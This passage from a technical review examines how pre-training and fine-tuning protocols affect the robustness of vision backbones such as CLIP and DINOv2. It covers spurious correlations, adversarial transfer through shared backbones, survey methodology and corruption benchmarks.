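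Another test used CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity portraits, to classify hair as blond or not. Of the people pictured, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so a model can do well overall by classifying every man as not blond. The score was therefore the lowest accuracy among four groups: blond women, non-blond women, blond men and non-blond men. CLIP's ViT-B/32, fine-tuned on CelebA, showed little effective robustness over models trained from scratch.

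Cohen-Wang and colleagues then built a data set of 64 images by pairing photographs of women with copies edited to show the opposite hair colour. Everything outside the hair stayed the same, so only the hair could predict the label. Fine-tuning on these 64 images made CLIP more robust than fine-tuning on all of CelebA, even though the set contained no men. Networks trained from scratch needed many more such images to reach comparable accuracy. Balancing the two classes without editing the images also helped, but less.

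This result required more than 64 images. Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose the learning rate by averaging results over 32 sets of that size, drawn from a pool of 16,000 images. Someone with only 64 images would have to guess the learning rate.

### Where the theorem stops applying

Logistic regression has one layer, fixed inputs and a single best solution within the subspace. In a deep network, earlier layers change the features that later layers receive, there is no single best solution, and training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum.

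Stopping fine-tuning early matters even on in-support shifts. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP from its zero-shot classifier with a low learning rate or for few epochs, the model kept substantial effective robustness under the spurious tint. It was also less accurate on both the original and the shifted images, so few users would choose these settings. Still, a bias in the data does not immediately erase the effects of pre-training, although the theorem might suggest that it does.

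The theorem also compares different starting weights for the same inputs, whereas in linear probing two frozen backbones give the output layer different features for the same photograph. If one backbone does not encode the background, the linear layer cannot learn to rely on it, so the choice of backbone can affect robustness to in-support shifts too.

### Linear probing and full fine-tuning reverse a comparison

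The survey by Hesse and colleagues shows how much the adaptation method can matter. It compares self-supervised backbones with supervised ones, both with a linear probe and after full fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k. Each cell gives the supervised average first.

| Average score | Linear probe, 13 pairs | Full fine-tuning, 25 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reference accuracy | 0.81 / 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.84 |
| Relative accuracy under attack | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.16 / 0.24 |
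| Relative accuracy under corruption | 0.66 / 0.61 | 0.67 / 0.73 |
| Relative accuracy under domain change | 0.58 / 0.59 | 0.58 / 0.73 |
| Object focus | 0.93 / 0.88 | 0.93 / 0.95 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.0047 / 0.0029 | 0.0034 / 0.0045 |

With linear probes, self-supervised backbones keep half as much of their accuracy under attack as supervised ones, but after full fine-tuning they keep 1.5 times as much. The two columns contain different models, so this comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning makes self-supervised features robust. The linear-probe group consists mostly of DINO and DINOv2 networks, while the fine-tuned group includes several ConvNeXt V2 networks, which learn by masked reconstruction. The supervised averages also differ between the columns (0.20 and 0.16), although supervised training did not change.

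Hesse and colleagues attribute the better results after fine-tuning to larger pre-training data sets and a smaller gap between the training and test images. More data probably doesn't explain the gain under attack. In the same survey, transformers trained on ImageNet-21k were less robust to attacks than those trained on ImageNet-1k, and for convolutional networks the difference was only 0.01. One of the best fine-tuned models, the transformer Hiera-B, used only ImageNet-1k and still kept 23% of its accuracy under attack and 76% under domain change.

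The reversal under attack also depends on the attacks being weak. The earlier comparison showed that with AutoAttack, the difference almost disappears under both methods of adaptation. The gain under domain change is more useful in practice. Multiplying by reference accuracy gives about 61% accuracy for the fine-tuned self-supervised models and 47% for their supervised counterparts. Linear probes show no such gain, which is consistent with the finding that a frozen DINO backbone had no clear advantage on generated images of snow, fog and unusual styles. Separating the effect of fine-tuning from that of the backbone would require adapting the same checkpoints both ways and reporting the results pair by pair.

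### What later labelled stages do

Multistep and fusion protocols already contain a round of fine-tuning before the user receives the checkpoint. Applying the theorem twice gives a rough idea of what happens. Suppose a model starts at $w_{\mathrm{init}}$ and trains first on data set $A$ and then on data set $B$. It ends at

$$\hat{w} = w^*_B + \mathrm{proj}_{W_B^\perp}\bigl(w^*_A + \mathrm{proj}_{W_A^\perp} w_{\mathrm{init}}\bigr).$$

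The last data set determines the weights in every direction it covers, and the data set before it determines them only in the remaining directions. In a multistep protocol, $A$ is ImageNet-22k and $B$ is ImageNet-1k. The last stage fits the model to the 1,000 classes, but the earlier stage can still influence how the model treats the kinds of images that ImageNet-1k lacks. In a fusion protocol, CLIP training supplies $w_{\mathrm{init}}$. A labelled stage on the large and varied ImageNet-22k should then erase more of CLIP's influence than a stage on ImageNet-1k alone. This prediction comes from a linear model, and none of the works described here tested it.

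Hesse and colleagues' comparison of ImageNet-21k with ImageNet-1k is the closest test of multistep training, since every model in their survey must ultimately predict the ImageNet-1k classes. With ImageNet-21k, relative accuracy under corruption rose from 0.67 to 0.71 for convolutional networks and from 0.69 to 0.75 for transformers. Under domain change, it rose from 0.61 to 0.69 for transformers but stayed at 0.60 for convolutional networks. So the benefit of an earlier labelled stage can survive the final stage, but it depends on the architecture.

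Some of the 55 pre-trained models studied by Cohen-Wang and colleagues are CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, so they provide evidence on fusion. Zero-shot CLIP models lose much less accuracy on ImageNet-V2 than ordinary ImageNet models do, but after fine-tuning on ImageNet, none of the 55 models is far above the baseline on that test. Fine-tuning therefore seems to remove CLIP's advantage on new photographs, although some pre-trained models keep theirs on sketches. The pattern is less clear for adversarial fine-tuning. In the 40-backbone benchmark, fusion was the best starting point for a ViT-B but the worst for a ConvNeXt-B.

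Self-supervised and supervised training can also be done at the same time. Munia, Nayla and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, compared pre-training followed by adaptation with joint training, which minimises the sum of the two losses. They tested eight self-supervised methods on eleven data sets, including medical and satellite images. Joint training was more efficient and worked well with few labels, but separate stages were more reliable in specialised domains. For classification, however, the backbone stayed frozen after pre-training, whereas joint training could adjust it to the labels, so the two approaches differed in more than the order of the losses.

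### How fine-tuning erodes CLIP's robustness

When Radford and colleagues introduced CLIP in 2021, they found that training a linear classifier on ImageNet made the model more accurate on ImageNet but slightly less accurate on other natural images. Later work found a similar trade-off with full fine-tuning, and *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) describes the loss of robustness as often notable.

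Part of this loss arises because effective robustness is measured against a baseline that rises with ImageNet accuracy. The linear classifier raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 85.4%. If a baseline with a slope of 1 on the logit scale predicts 64% under some shift at the lower accuracy, it would predict 76% at the higher one. A model whose accuracy under shift stays the same would therefore lose 12 points of effective robustness. The loss matters to a user only if accuracy under shift falls, or if a better method could have raised it.

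Full fine-tuning can reduce robustness. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) reports that Kumar and colleagues showed in 2022 that it can distort pre-trained features and lead to poor results under distribution shift. This happens because the new output layer usually starts with random weights, and the backbone changes to fit it.

A network with one feature can show this. Let the backbone compute $g(x) = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, and let the output be $v\,g(x)$. Pre-training has found $b = (1, 1)$, and the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$, so the ideal output weight is $v = 1$. The only fine-tuning example is $x = (1, 0)$, and $v$ starts at 0. With a squared-error loss and very small steps, $v$ and $b_1$ both change, but $v^2 - b_1^2$ stays at $-1$. Training ends when $v\,b_1 = 1$, which gives $v \approx 0.79$ and $b_1 \approx 1.27$. The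 network then gives the correct output for the fine-tuning example. But $b_2$ is still 1, because $x_2$ is 0 in that example, so for the input $(0, 1)$ the network returns 0.79 instead of 1.

The initial weight on $x_2$ is unchanged, as it would be in the theorem, but it no longer suits the output layer. Training the output layer first, known as linear probing, avoids this. With $b$ frozen, $v$ goes to 1 and the error is zero, so full fine-tuning then changes nothing. On real data some error remains, so starting with linear probing reduces the distortion but may not prevent it entirely.

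Weight averaging is another remedy, which Wortsman and colleagues proposed in 2021. If $\theta_0$ contains the weights of the zero-shot model and $\theta_1$ those after fine-tuning, the user takes

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The result is a single network of the same size, so it costs no more to run. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* credits this method with gains on both the fine-tuning distribution and shifted data. In the example with cats and dogs, averaging $(0, 2)$ and $(1.10, 2)$ equally gives $(0.55, 2)$, which halves the weight on the background and keeps the night cue. Averaging can therefore undo some of what a biased data set has taught the model, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect it to be most valuable in that situation.

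*TRACER* (2026) gives an overview of methods that keep the model close to its starting point during fine-tuning rather than afterwards. L2-SP penalizes the distance between the current weights and the pre-trained ones. Knowledge distillation constrains the outputs instead, by training the model to agree with the zero-shot classifier. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* also constrains the function the network computes rather than its weights, and reports consistent improvements in accuracy and robustness across CLIP architectures.

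Other methods don't refer to the starting point. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP's ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 on ImageNet with a penalty that favours simpler functions. This raised accuracy on ImageNet and on all five shifted sets. The advantage held for every value of $\alpha$ when the researchers averaged the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. Weight averaging alone therefore does not give the best available trade-off, and some of the loss under ordinary fine-tuning is avoidable.

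### Backgrounds that predict the label

All these remedies help less when the fine-tuning data contain no exceptions to a bias. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested CLIP and SigLIP 2 on Waterbirds, which shows waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto scenes of water and land. The background matches the bird in 95% or 100% of the training images, while the test images include all four combinations equally often. Zaazou and Thomas also built a similar task from photographs of people, in which the model predicts gender and the training images show women in kitchens and men on construction sites. The table gives CLIP's accuracy on the worst group.

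| Adaptation of CLIP's ViT-B/16 | Birds, 95% | Birds, 100% | People, 95% | People, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 51.3% | 51.3% | 48.3% | 48.3% |
| Linear probe | 61.6% | 24.5% | 23.4% | 5.3% |
| Linear probe, then full fine-tuning | 72.6% | 23.8% | 54.2% | 4.9% |
| Weight averaging | 67.0% | 22.0% | 57.4% | 32.7% |
| Last layer reweighted (DFR) | 91.3% | – | 66.8% | – |

When every training image fits the pattern, adaptation makes CLIP much worse. Linear probing before fine-tuning does not help, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues also found for their in-support shifts. Weight averaging helps with people but not with birds. The poor result for birds probably reflects the choice of $\alpha$, since $\alpha = 0$ would return the zero-shot model. The validation images also had no exceptions to the pattern, so they gave no reason to prefer a lower value. Reweighting works best on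 the 95% data, but it requires examples from every group.

Multimodal checkpoints can differ in their initial bias, depending on the task. Without adaptation, CLIP and SigLIP 2 are almost equal on birds, at 51.3% and 50.9%, but on people SigLIP 2 leads by 64.2% to 48.3%. Training a linear probe on fully biased data leaves the backbone unchanged but reduces this 16-point lead to 4 points, with both models below 10%.

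Zaazou and Thomas suggest that image-text training stores objects and backgrounds as separate parts of the features, which a classifier can then pick up. They pasted objects onto backgrounds and measured how close the features of the combined image come to the sum of the features of its parts:

$$S = \cos\bigl(g(I_{a,b}),\; g(I_a) + g(I_b)\bigr).$$

For a ViT-B/16, the average score was 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP, 0.72 to 0.75 for supervised backbones, 0.73 for MAE and 0.66 for DINOv2. But a high score does not require separate parts. If the features of any two images had a cosine similarity of 0.8, the score would be 0.84 whatever the images showed. Zaazou and Thomas note that these models' image features occupy a narrow cone. They also did not test supervised or self-supervised backbones on Waterbirds, so we can't tell from the scores which protocol leads to more background errors.

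One remedy changes the backbone before any training on the biased data. It pastes each object onto many random backgrounds and averages the resulting features, which cancels most of what is specific to any one background. The backbone is then trained to produce this average for the object in any setting. With a linear probe trained on fully biased data, CLIP's worst-group accuracy rises from 24.5% to 91.8% on birds and from 5.3% to 74.7% on people. A control trained on the same composite images with ordinary class labels reached 71.4% on birds and 64.6% on people.

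This is an exception to the rule that pre-training cannot help with biased data. As the argument about frozen features suggests, a linear layer can make little use of the background if the backbone discards it. The test on birds favoured the method, because the extra training took its birds and scenes from the same sources as Waterbirds. But the method also improved worst-group accuracy by 30 points on real photographs of cars and trucks, even though the extra training included no trucks. It is still unknown whether the benefit would survive full fine-tuning, which could teach the backbone to encode the background again.

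### Attacks through a shared backbone

Fine-tuning may also preserve weaknesses. Many applications start from the same few public backbones, which an attacker can download too. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) tested how well attacks carry over to models that someone else has adapted. They trained 352 classifiers from 21 self-supervised backbones on four data sets, training only new output layers in some and all the weights in others. They ran about 20,000 comparisons in which the attacker adapts the target's backbone, computes adversarial images for this substitute with PGD, and uses them against the target.

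These attacks were nearly as effective as attacks with full access when the target had a frozen backbone, but much weaker when the target's owner had tuned all the weights. Not knowing which of these methods the owner had used hurt the attacker most, followed by not knowing the data set. Not knowing the number of output layers mattered least.

Arakelyan and colleagues also tried an attack that needs no substitute, no labels and no knowledge of the task. It uses PGD to find a small change that moves the features of the public backbone $g$ as far as possible from those of the original image, by maximising

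$$1 - \cos\bigl(g(x'),\, g(x)\bigr).$$

They report that this attack was nearly as effective as one with full access, and that it worked whether or not the owner had tuned all the weights. This is unsurprising for a frozen backbone, because the target computes the same features as the public pre-trained model. But the attack's success on fully tuned networks means they still share weaknesses with that model.

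Their claim that the attack beats strong black-box methods is less convincing. They allowed the competing method only 10 queries per image, although the paper notes that such methods typically need 1,000 to 100,000. Their measure of success also counts every misclassified image, including those the target would have got wrong without the attack.

The logistic-regression theorem may explain why a backbone's weaknesses persist after fine-tuning. Adversarial patterns may lie largely in directions in which ordinary photographs hardly vary, so fine-tuning leaves the corresponding weights unchanged. But the same reasoning predicts that robustness from adversarial pre-training would also survive, and in the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier it did not. Ordinary fine-tuning of all weights reduced accuracy under attack to 0%, even after adversarial pre-training. Because the weaknesses of a public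 backbone can survive fine-tuning, a user who downloads one should test the adapted model against attacks computed on the original checkpoint, even after tuning every weight.

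## What a fair comparison of published checkpoints must hold fixed

Large surveys of published backbones disagree about which ones to use. *Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023) compared backbones on classification, object detection, segmentation and image retrieval in more than 1,500 training runs, and found that convolutional networks with supervised pre-training on large data sets did best on most tasks. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* favours the same kind of network for adversarial fine-tuning. Hesse and colleagues, however, found that transformers beat convolutional networks on almost every measure, and they recommend self-supervised pre-training followed by full fine-tuning.

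### Why the surveys disagree

Surveys compare self-supervised and supervised backbones pre-trained on very different amounts of data. In Goldblum and colleagues' survey, most self-supervised backbones were trained on ImageNet-1k, while the best supervised ones were trained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 11 times as many images. Among backbones trained on similar amounts of data, self-supervised and image-text pre-training did better on classification and retrieval, while supervised pre-training still led in detection and segmentation. With a ViT-B, self-supervised methods beat supervised training on ImageNet-1k but lost to supervised training on ImageNet-21k.

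In the survey by Hesse and colleagues, by contrast, the self-supervised models often have the advantage in data. Their fine-tuned self-supervised group includes DINOv2, which trained on 142 million images. Two of their ViT-B/16s trained only on ImageNet-1k, one supervised and one with MAE followed by fine-tuning. The MAE network scored higher under attack (0.25 vs. 0.18), corruption (0.71 vs. 0.66) and domain change (0.58 vs. 0.56). Its gain under domain change is only 0.02, compared with an average of 0.15 over all 25 pairs. Extra data could explain much of that average gain, although Hiera-B reached 0.76 with ImageNet-1k alone.

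Studies also differ in the data they use to adapt backbones. Hesse and colleagues used networks fine-tuned on all of ImageNet-1k and tested them on the same classes. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* gave each backbone at most 6,922 images per task, which may disadvantage features that need a lot of adjustment. CLIP's results also depend on adaptation. Goldblum and colleagues trained or fine-tuned every network before testing it on shifted images, and CLIP's ViT-B came third, behind a supervised ConvNeXt-B and SwinV2-B. Hesse and colleagues tested CLIP zero-shot, which preserves more of its advantage on sketches and renditions.

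Model size probably contributes as well. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* includes no models above 90 million parameters, and Goldblum and colleagues included almost nothing larger than ConvNeXt-B. In their results, the rank correlation between parameter count and performance was 0.58 for ViTs and 0.35 for convolutional networks, so a survey with larger models should favour transformers. But size cannot explain the results of Hesse and colleagues, who compared 46 convolutional networks with 46 transformers of nearly equal size, averaging 40 million parameters. Many of those convolutional networks are RegNets, which date from 2020. The other two surveys single out the newer ConvNeXt-B, and one convolutional network can perform best even if convolutional networks do poorly on average.

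The surveys also used different attacks. Goldblum and colleagues found ViTs more vulnerable to PGD than convolutional networks, whereas Hesse and colleagues report that transformers kept 20% of their accuracy under attack and convolutional networks 11%. That difference does not meet even their loosest criterion for significance. They report the same two figures for AutoAttack, probably because of a copying error, since AutoAttack reduces almost every other ordinary group to below 10%. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* attacked networks after adversarial fine-tuning, which is a different test.

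Finally, the overall ranking by Hesse and colleagues mostly reflects qualities other than robustness. The three robustness scores together carry one sixth of the weight, as much as the number of parameters. The top five backbones were all trained with self-supervised or semi-supervised methods, but two of them are convolutional.

### Choosing a checkpoint and explaining its robustness

Someone choosing a backbone should compare the available checkpoints as they are. They only need to adapt and test each one the way they will in practice. If a supervised ConvNeXt-B does best on their task, it doesn't matter whether that is because of the labels, the images or the architecture.

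A researcher who wants to know what a protocol does needs to know how the same network would have turned out under another one. Let $A(p, c)$ be the accuracy under shift of a network with protocol $p$ and other conditions $c$, such as its data and architecture. A comparison of two published checkpoints measures

$$A(p_1,c_1) - A(p_0,c_0) = \underbrace{A(p_1,c_1) - A(p_0,c_1)}_{\text{effect of the protocol}} + \underbrace{A(p_0,c_1) - A(p_0,c_0)}_{\text{effect of the other conditions}}.$$

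The second term is zero only if the other conditions are equal or make no difference. These are the main ones:

| Condition | What to fix or measure | Example of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The same network, including patch size | DINOv2's ViTs use 14-pixel patches, most others 16-pixel patches |
| Parameters | Those of the image encoder only | Hesse and colleagues' counts for CLIP include the text encoder |
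| Images seen | Distinct images and number of passes | ImageNet-1k has 1.28 million images, LAION-2B has 2.3 billion pairs |
| Data source and curation | The same collection and filter | Filtering by CLIP score favours images with writing |
| Augmentation | The same alterations, or results for several sets | Removing some of BYOL's cost it 6 or 7 points under attack |
| Training length | The same number of passes or the same compute | Later labelled stages add training time |
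| Resolution | The same input size | Some checkpoints take 384-pixel images, others 224-pixel ones |
| Output layer | The same type, trained on the same images | Zero-shot CLIP against a trained ImageNet classifier |
| Tuning | Number of trials and compute | Large networks complete fewer trials per hour |
| Attack | The same method and several strengths | Some gains under PGD vanish under AutoAttack |

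Some surveys leave several of these factors uncontrolled. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on altered images, some with coloured geometric masks. They used zero-shot classifiers for CLIP but linear layers that they trained for DINO and MAE, and they used each model's standard preprocessing. The average attack success rate was 34.3% for supervised models, 28.4% for self-supervised ones and 27.9% for contrastive ones.

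Size alone could produce a gap like this. Zimmerli and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the attack success rate by 13.4 points. If that estimate is right, self-supervised models that were 2.8 times as large as the supervised ones would have an attack success rate 5.9 points lower even if the protocol had no effect. The estimate is uncertain because larger models also tended to be trained on more data.

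No experiment can equalise everything, because supervised training needs images with labels, CLIP needs images with text, and most images lack one or the other, as the work on ImageNet-Captions and YFCC-15M showed. Limiting every protocol to images that have both makes the comparison fairer but changes the question, because photographs whose owners named the object may be unusually clear. It also prevents the study from measuring one of the main benefits of self-supervised training, its ability to use images that lack labels or text.

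Two networks can be pre-trained with the same augmentations, but the comparison may not be fair. The strong colour distortion that helped SimCLR lowered the accuracy of a supervised ResNet-50. Training each network with each set of augmentations would show how much of the difference between the networks comes from augmentation. Adversarial training takes far more compute per image, so researchers who compare it with other methods have to choose between equal numbers of images and equal compute.

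### An example with ViT-B/16

The ViT-B/16 suits this comparison because researchers have published versions of it trained under every protocol in this report. The table combines the checkpoint list in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* with networks from the other studies. Its columns give the data used in the first stage. "None" means none of these studies used such a network, although one may exist elsewhere.

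| Protocol | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k | Image-text collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | AugReg | AugReg | None |
| Self-supervised | DINO, MAE, MoCo v3 | None | SimCLR on YFCC-15M |
| Multimodal | None | None | CLIP on LAION-2B, YFCC-15M, DataComp or MetaCLIP data; SigLIP and SigLIP 2 on WebLI |
| Multistep, ending with ImageNet-1k | – | AugReg | None |
| Fusion, ending with ImageNet-1k | None | None | CLIP on LAION-2B |
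| Robust | One supervised network | None | None |

A short name may not be enough to identify a checkpoint. The result tables in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* use the short name "vit_b,clip,laion2b" for both the multimodal and the fusion network, so readers can distinguish them only by another column. For the robust ViT-B, only one of the paper's two lists gives a download identifier. Anyone repeating the comparison should record the full identifier and check it against the publisher's description.

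The table has no supervised network trained on LAION-2B and no CLIP network trained on ImageNet-21k, so every comparison between supervised training and CLIP also changes the images. The two networks trained on YFCC-15M, one with CLIP and one with SimCLR, come closest to separating the effect of captions from that of the images, because both used the same collection.

The next table compares matched pairs of the ViT-B/16s in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*. The last two columns give the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, after 50 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning with each loss.

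| Change of checkpoint | What changes | TRADES | Classic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ImageNet-1k to supervised ImageNet-21k | Images and label set | −11 | −9 |
| Supervised ImageNet-21k to multistep | One added labelled stage | −5 | −4 |
| CLIP to fusion | One added labelled stage | +8 | −9 |
| Supervised to MAE, both ImageNet-1k | Objective, augmentation, training length | −5 | −2 |
| Supervised to DINO, both ImageNet-1k | Objective, augmentation, training length | −24 | −16 |
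| Supervised to robust, both ImageNet-1k | Attacked images, training recipe | −11 | −12 |
| Supervised ImageNet-21k to CLIP on LAION-2B | Almost everything except the architecture | +12 | −1 |

The second and third rows come closest to changing a single factor. Adding an ImageNet-1k stage to CLIP raises accuracy by 8 points with one fine-tuning loss but lowers it by 9 with the other. So even a comparison of two checkpoints that differ in only one factor measures the effect of a pre-training protocol only for the fine-tuning method used. Each configuration has only one result per data set and test, so we can't tell how much these differences would vary if the researchers repeated the fine-tuning.

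### From single pairs to a general effect

To claim that a protocol improves robustness in general, researchers need pairs from several architectures. Suppose that five matched pairs differ by +4, +1, −2, +6 and +1 points. The average difference is $\bar d = 2$, and the standard deviation is $s = 3.08$. With $n = 5$ independent pairs, the 95% interval is

$$\bar d \pm t_{0.975,\,n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n} = 2 \pm 2.776 \times \frac{3.08}{\sqrt5} \approx 2 \pm 3.8,$$

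or from about −1.8 to +5.8 points. These pairs are compatible with a substantial benefit and with a small harm. If the spread stayed the same, it would take 12 independent pairs to bring the margin below 2 points.

Published checkpoints are rarely independent. Those from one family usually share code, augmentation and training settings, and some start from the same weights, so a weakness in the shared recipe appears in every pair. Surveys can add to this dependence by reusing one checkpoint in several pairs. In the linear-probe comparison by Hesse and colleagues, a supervised ViT-B/16 and a supervised DeiT-S fill eight of the 13 supervised entries.

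The cost of reusing a checkpoint is easy to calculate. Suppose that every network's score contains independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and that four self-supervised networks are compared with the same supervised one. The average of the four differences has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{4} + \sigma^2 = 1.25\,\sigma^2.$$

Treating the four pairs as independent gives a variance of $2\sigma^2/4 = 0.5\,\sigma^2$, so the true standard error is about 1.6 times the calculated one. Testing more self-supervised networks against the same baseline cannot reduce the variance below $\sigma^2$.

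Repeating the comparison with each architecture family left out in turn shows whether the result depends on any one family. In the invented example, suppose the differences of +4 and +6 come from ViTs, the two differences of +1 from ConvNeXts, and the difference of −2 from a Swin transformer.

| Pairs included | Average difference |
|---|---|
| All five | +2.0 |
| Without ViT | 0.0 |
| Without ConvNeXt | +2.7 |
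| Without Swin | +3.0 |

The whole advantage depends on the ViTs. Averaging within each family first gives +5, +1 and −2, which average +1.3, with an interval from about −7.4 to +10.1. Three families are too few for a conclusion about architectures in general, however many checkpoints each contains.

Regression can also use checkpoints that have no exact partner. A simple model is

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 P_i + \beta_2 \log D_i + \beta_3 \log N_i + \gamma_{f(i)} + \varepsilon_i,$$

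where $y_i$ is the robustness score of checkpoint $i$, $P_i$ is 1 for the protocol of interest and 0 for the alternative, $D_i$ is the number of training images, and $N_i$ is the number of parameters in the image encoder. The term $\gamma_{f(i)}$ gives each architecture family its own baseline. The estimate of $\beta_1$ then comes from differences within families, and a family with only one protocol provides no direct evidence about it. If every self-supervised checkpoint also had more data, no regression could reliably separate the two effects.

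Kirupakaran (2026), in *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, provides a worked example of this kind of analysis. It covers 20 supervised ImageNet-1k classifiers from seven families and measures how far each can shrink its input images before it loses a set share of its accuracy. The smallest acceptable scale $S_c$ followed the line

$$S_c = 1.639 - 1.282\,A_{\mathrm{base}},$$

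where $A_{\mathrm{base}}$ is accuracy at normal size. A network with 80% accuracy could shrink images to about 61% of their normal scale, and one with 70% accuracy to about 74%. Accuracy alone explained 79.2% of the variance, and adding the number of parameters raised this to 79.3%.

Adding the families raised it to 85.9%. To test whether that improvement could be chance, Kirupakaran used a partial F-test, which compares the variance explained per added term with the variance that remains:

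$$F = \frac{(R^2_{\text{with families}} - R^2_{\text{without}})/q}{(1 - R^2_{\text{with families}})/(n-k)}.$$

Seven families add $q = 6$ terms, and $n - k$ is the number of models minus the number of fitted coefficients. The reported result, $F = 0.863$ with $p = 0.55$, is weak evidence that families don't matter, because a test with 20 models can easily miss real differences. Swin and ViT have one model each, so their family terms fit those models perfectly and leave nothing to test.

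Removing any one family left the correlation between accuracy and scale between −0.85 and −0.92. Kirupakaran also resampled the models 10,000 times to obtain an interval for the correlation. Resampling whole families would be safer, since models from the same family are not independent. Kirupakaran also wrongly describes models with a higher $S_c$ than expected from the line, such as Swin-T, as unusually tolerant of shrinking, when a higher $S_c$ means that a model needs larger images.

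### Equal trials or equal compute

Each fine-tuned network needs a learning rate and other settings, and the search for them can favour some backbones. Giving every backbone the same number of trials means large networks use more compute, while giving them all the same compute lets small networks try more settings. For example, if one trial takes 2 minutes for a small network and 20 minutes for a large one, 140 minutes is enough for 70 trials of the small network and 7 of the large one.

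More trials usually lead to a better result. If accuracy varied across settings like a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 70 trials would average about 4.7 points above the mean, and the best of 7 about 2.7. The small network would gain 2 points from the tuning budget alone. A scheduler that stops poor trials early reduces this advantage because it spends less time on bad settings.

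*A Guide to Robust Generalization* used equal compute, with 140 minutes per configuration and such a scheduler. Large backbones still did best, so equal compute does not explain their success, though it may have made it look smaller. The search used only a quarter of each validation set, which left 255 photographs for the 102 flower classes and 63 for the 21 land-use classes, so the chosen settings depend partly on luck.

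In ordinary fine-tuning, Goldblum and colleagues gave each pre-trained backbone the same number of trials, six combinations of three learning rates and two levels of weight decay. Such a grid favours networks whose best settings happen to lie in it. The searches were unequal when only 1% or 10% of ImageNet's labels were available. For transformers, three learning rates were combined with two other settings, while for convolutional networks only the learning rate was varied, and the paper lists two values for it.

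Giving each backbone the same amount of tuning compute suits users with a fixed budget, while giving each the same number of tuning trials comes closer to showing its potential. Researchers can avoid choosing between the two by plotting the best validation result against both the number of trials and the hours of compute used. If two curves are still rising when the search stops, the ranking may reflect the budget more than the backbones.

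### How the total score can change the winner

When a survey uses many tests, the method of combining their results can decide the ranking. The following invented example compares average accuracy, the Borda score and a standardised score for three models on three tests. The standardised score subtracts each test's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so every test has the same spread.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
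|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on sketches | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Accuracy under attack | 3% | 4% | 10% |
| Accuracy under heavy noise | 5% | 10% | 9% |
| Average accuracy | **29.3%** | 24.7% | 19.7% |
| Borda score | 2 | **4** | 3 |
| Average standardised score | −0.34 | +0.13 | **+0.21** |

Each model wins under one of the three scoring methods. Average accuracy favours A because the models' scores differ most on sketches. The Borda score favours B because it counts only the number of models beaten, so B's one-point lead over C under noise counts as much as A's 20-point lead on sketches. Standardising turns C's 6-point lead under attack into a large advantage because the other two models score almost the same there.

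The same thing happens with real checkpoints. After 5 epochs of full fine-tuning in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, CLIP's ViT-B with classic adversarial training ranks 14th of 80 by Borda score but 72nd by average accuracy, with an average of only 2.5%. A user would prefer the ConvNeXt-B with supervised ImageNet-22k pre-training and TRADES, which ranks sixth by average accuracy, with 19%, but 57th by Borda score.

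Standardised scores depend on the models used to calculate the mean and spread. Goldblum and colleagues calculate both from the backbones in each test, so adding a few poor backbones changes every backbone's score. Hesse and colleagues instead fix both using their 326 models, excluding the top and bottom 10% on each score. This keeps results comparable when someone adds a model, but it can give extreme weight to a test on which most models fail.

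The models' mean relative accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.03, so an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B that reaches 0.72 is about 23 standard deviations above the mean. AutoAttack contributes about 1.26 of this model's total score of 1.45, although the test has only one eighteenth of the total weight. When AutoAttack replaces FGSM and PGD, the top five models are all adversarially trained, whereas none of the original top five were.

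If a survey publishes the score for each test separately, readers can check how any weighting affects the total. A single total is useful to a particular user only when its weights reflect how much each kind of error matters to that user.

### Have web-trained models already seen the corruptions?

A test can favour one model even when the comparison holds every training condition fixed. Web datasets such as LAION already contain noisy, blurred and heavily compressed pictures like those in ImageNet-C. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests web-trained models on unfamiliar images, and propose a replacement.

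LAION-C has six artificial distortions, each at five strengths. They turn a photograph into a mosaic of smaller pictures, shift strips of it sideways, redraw it as bent vertical lines, cover it with geometric shapes, cover it with stickers, or change its brightness in a checkerboard pattern. Li and colleagues grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as bird, boat and chair, and selected 273 photographs for each. Applying every distortion at every strength gives 131,040 images.

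To measure how unfamiliar the images are, Li and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It summarises the features of each image set by their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and computes

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\bigl(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\bigr).$$

Measured with CLIP ViT-B features, the distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. A search of LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions also easily found pictures with similar damage.

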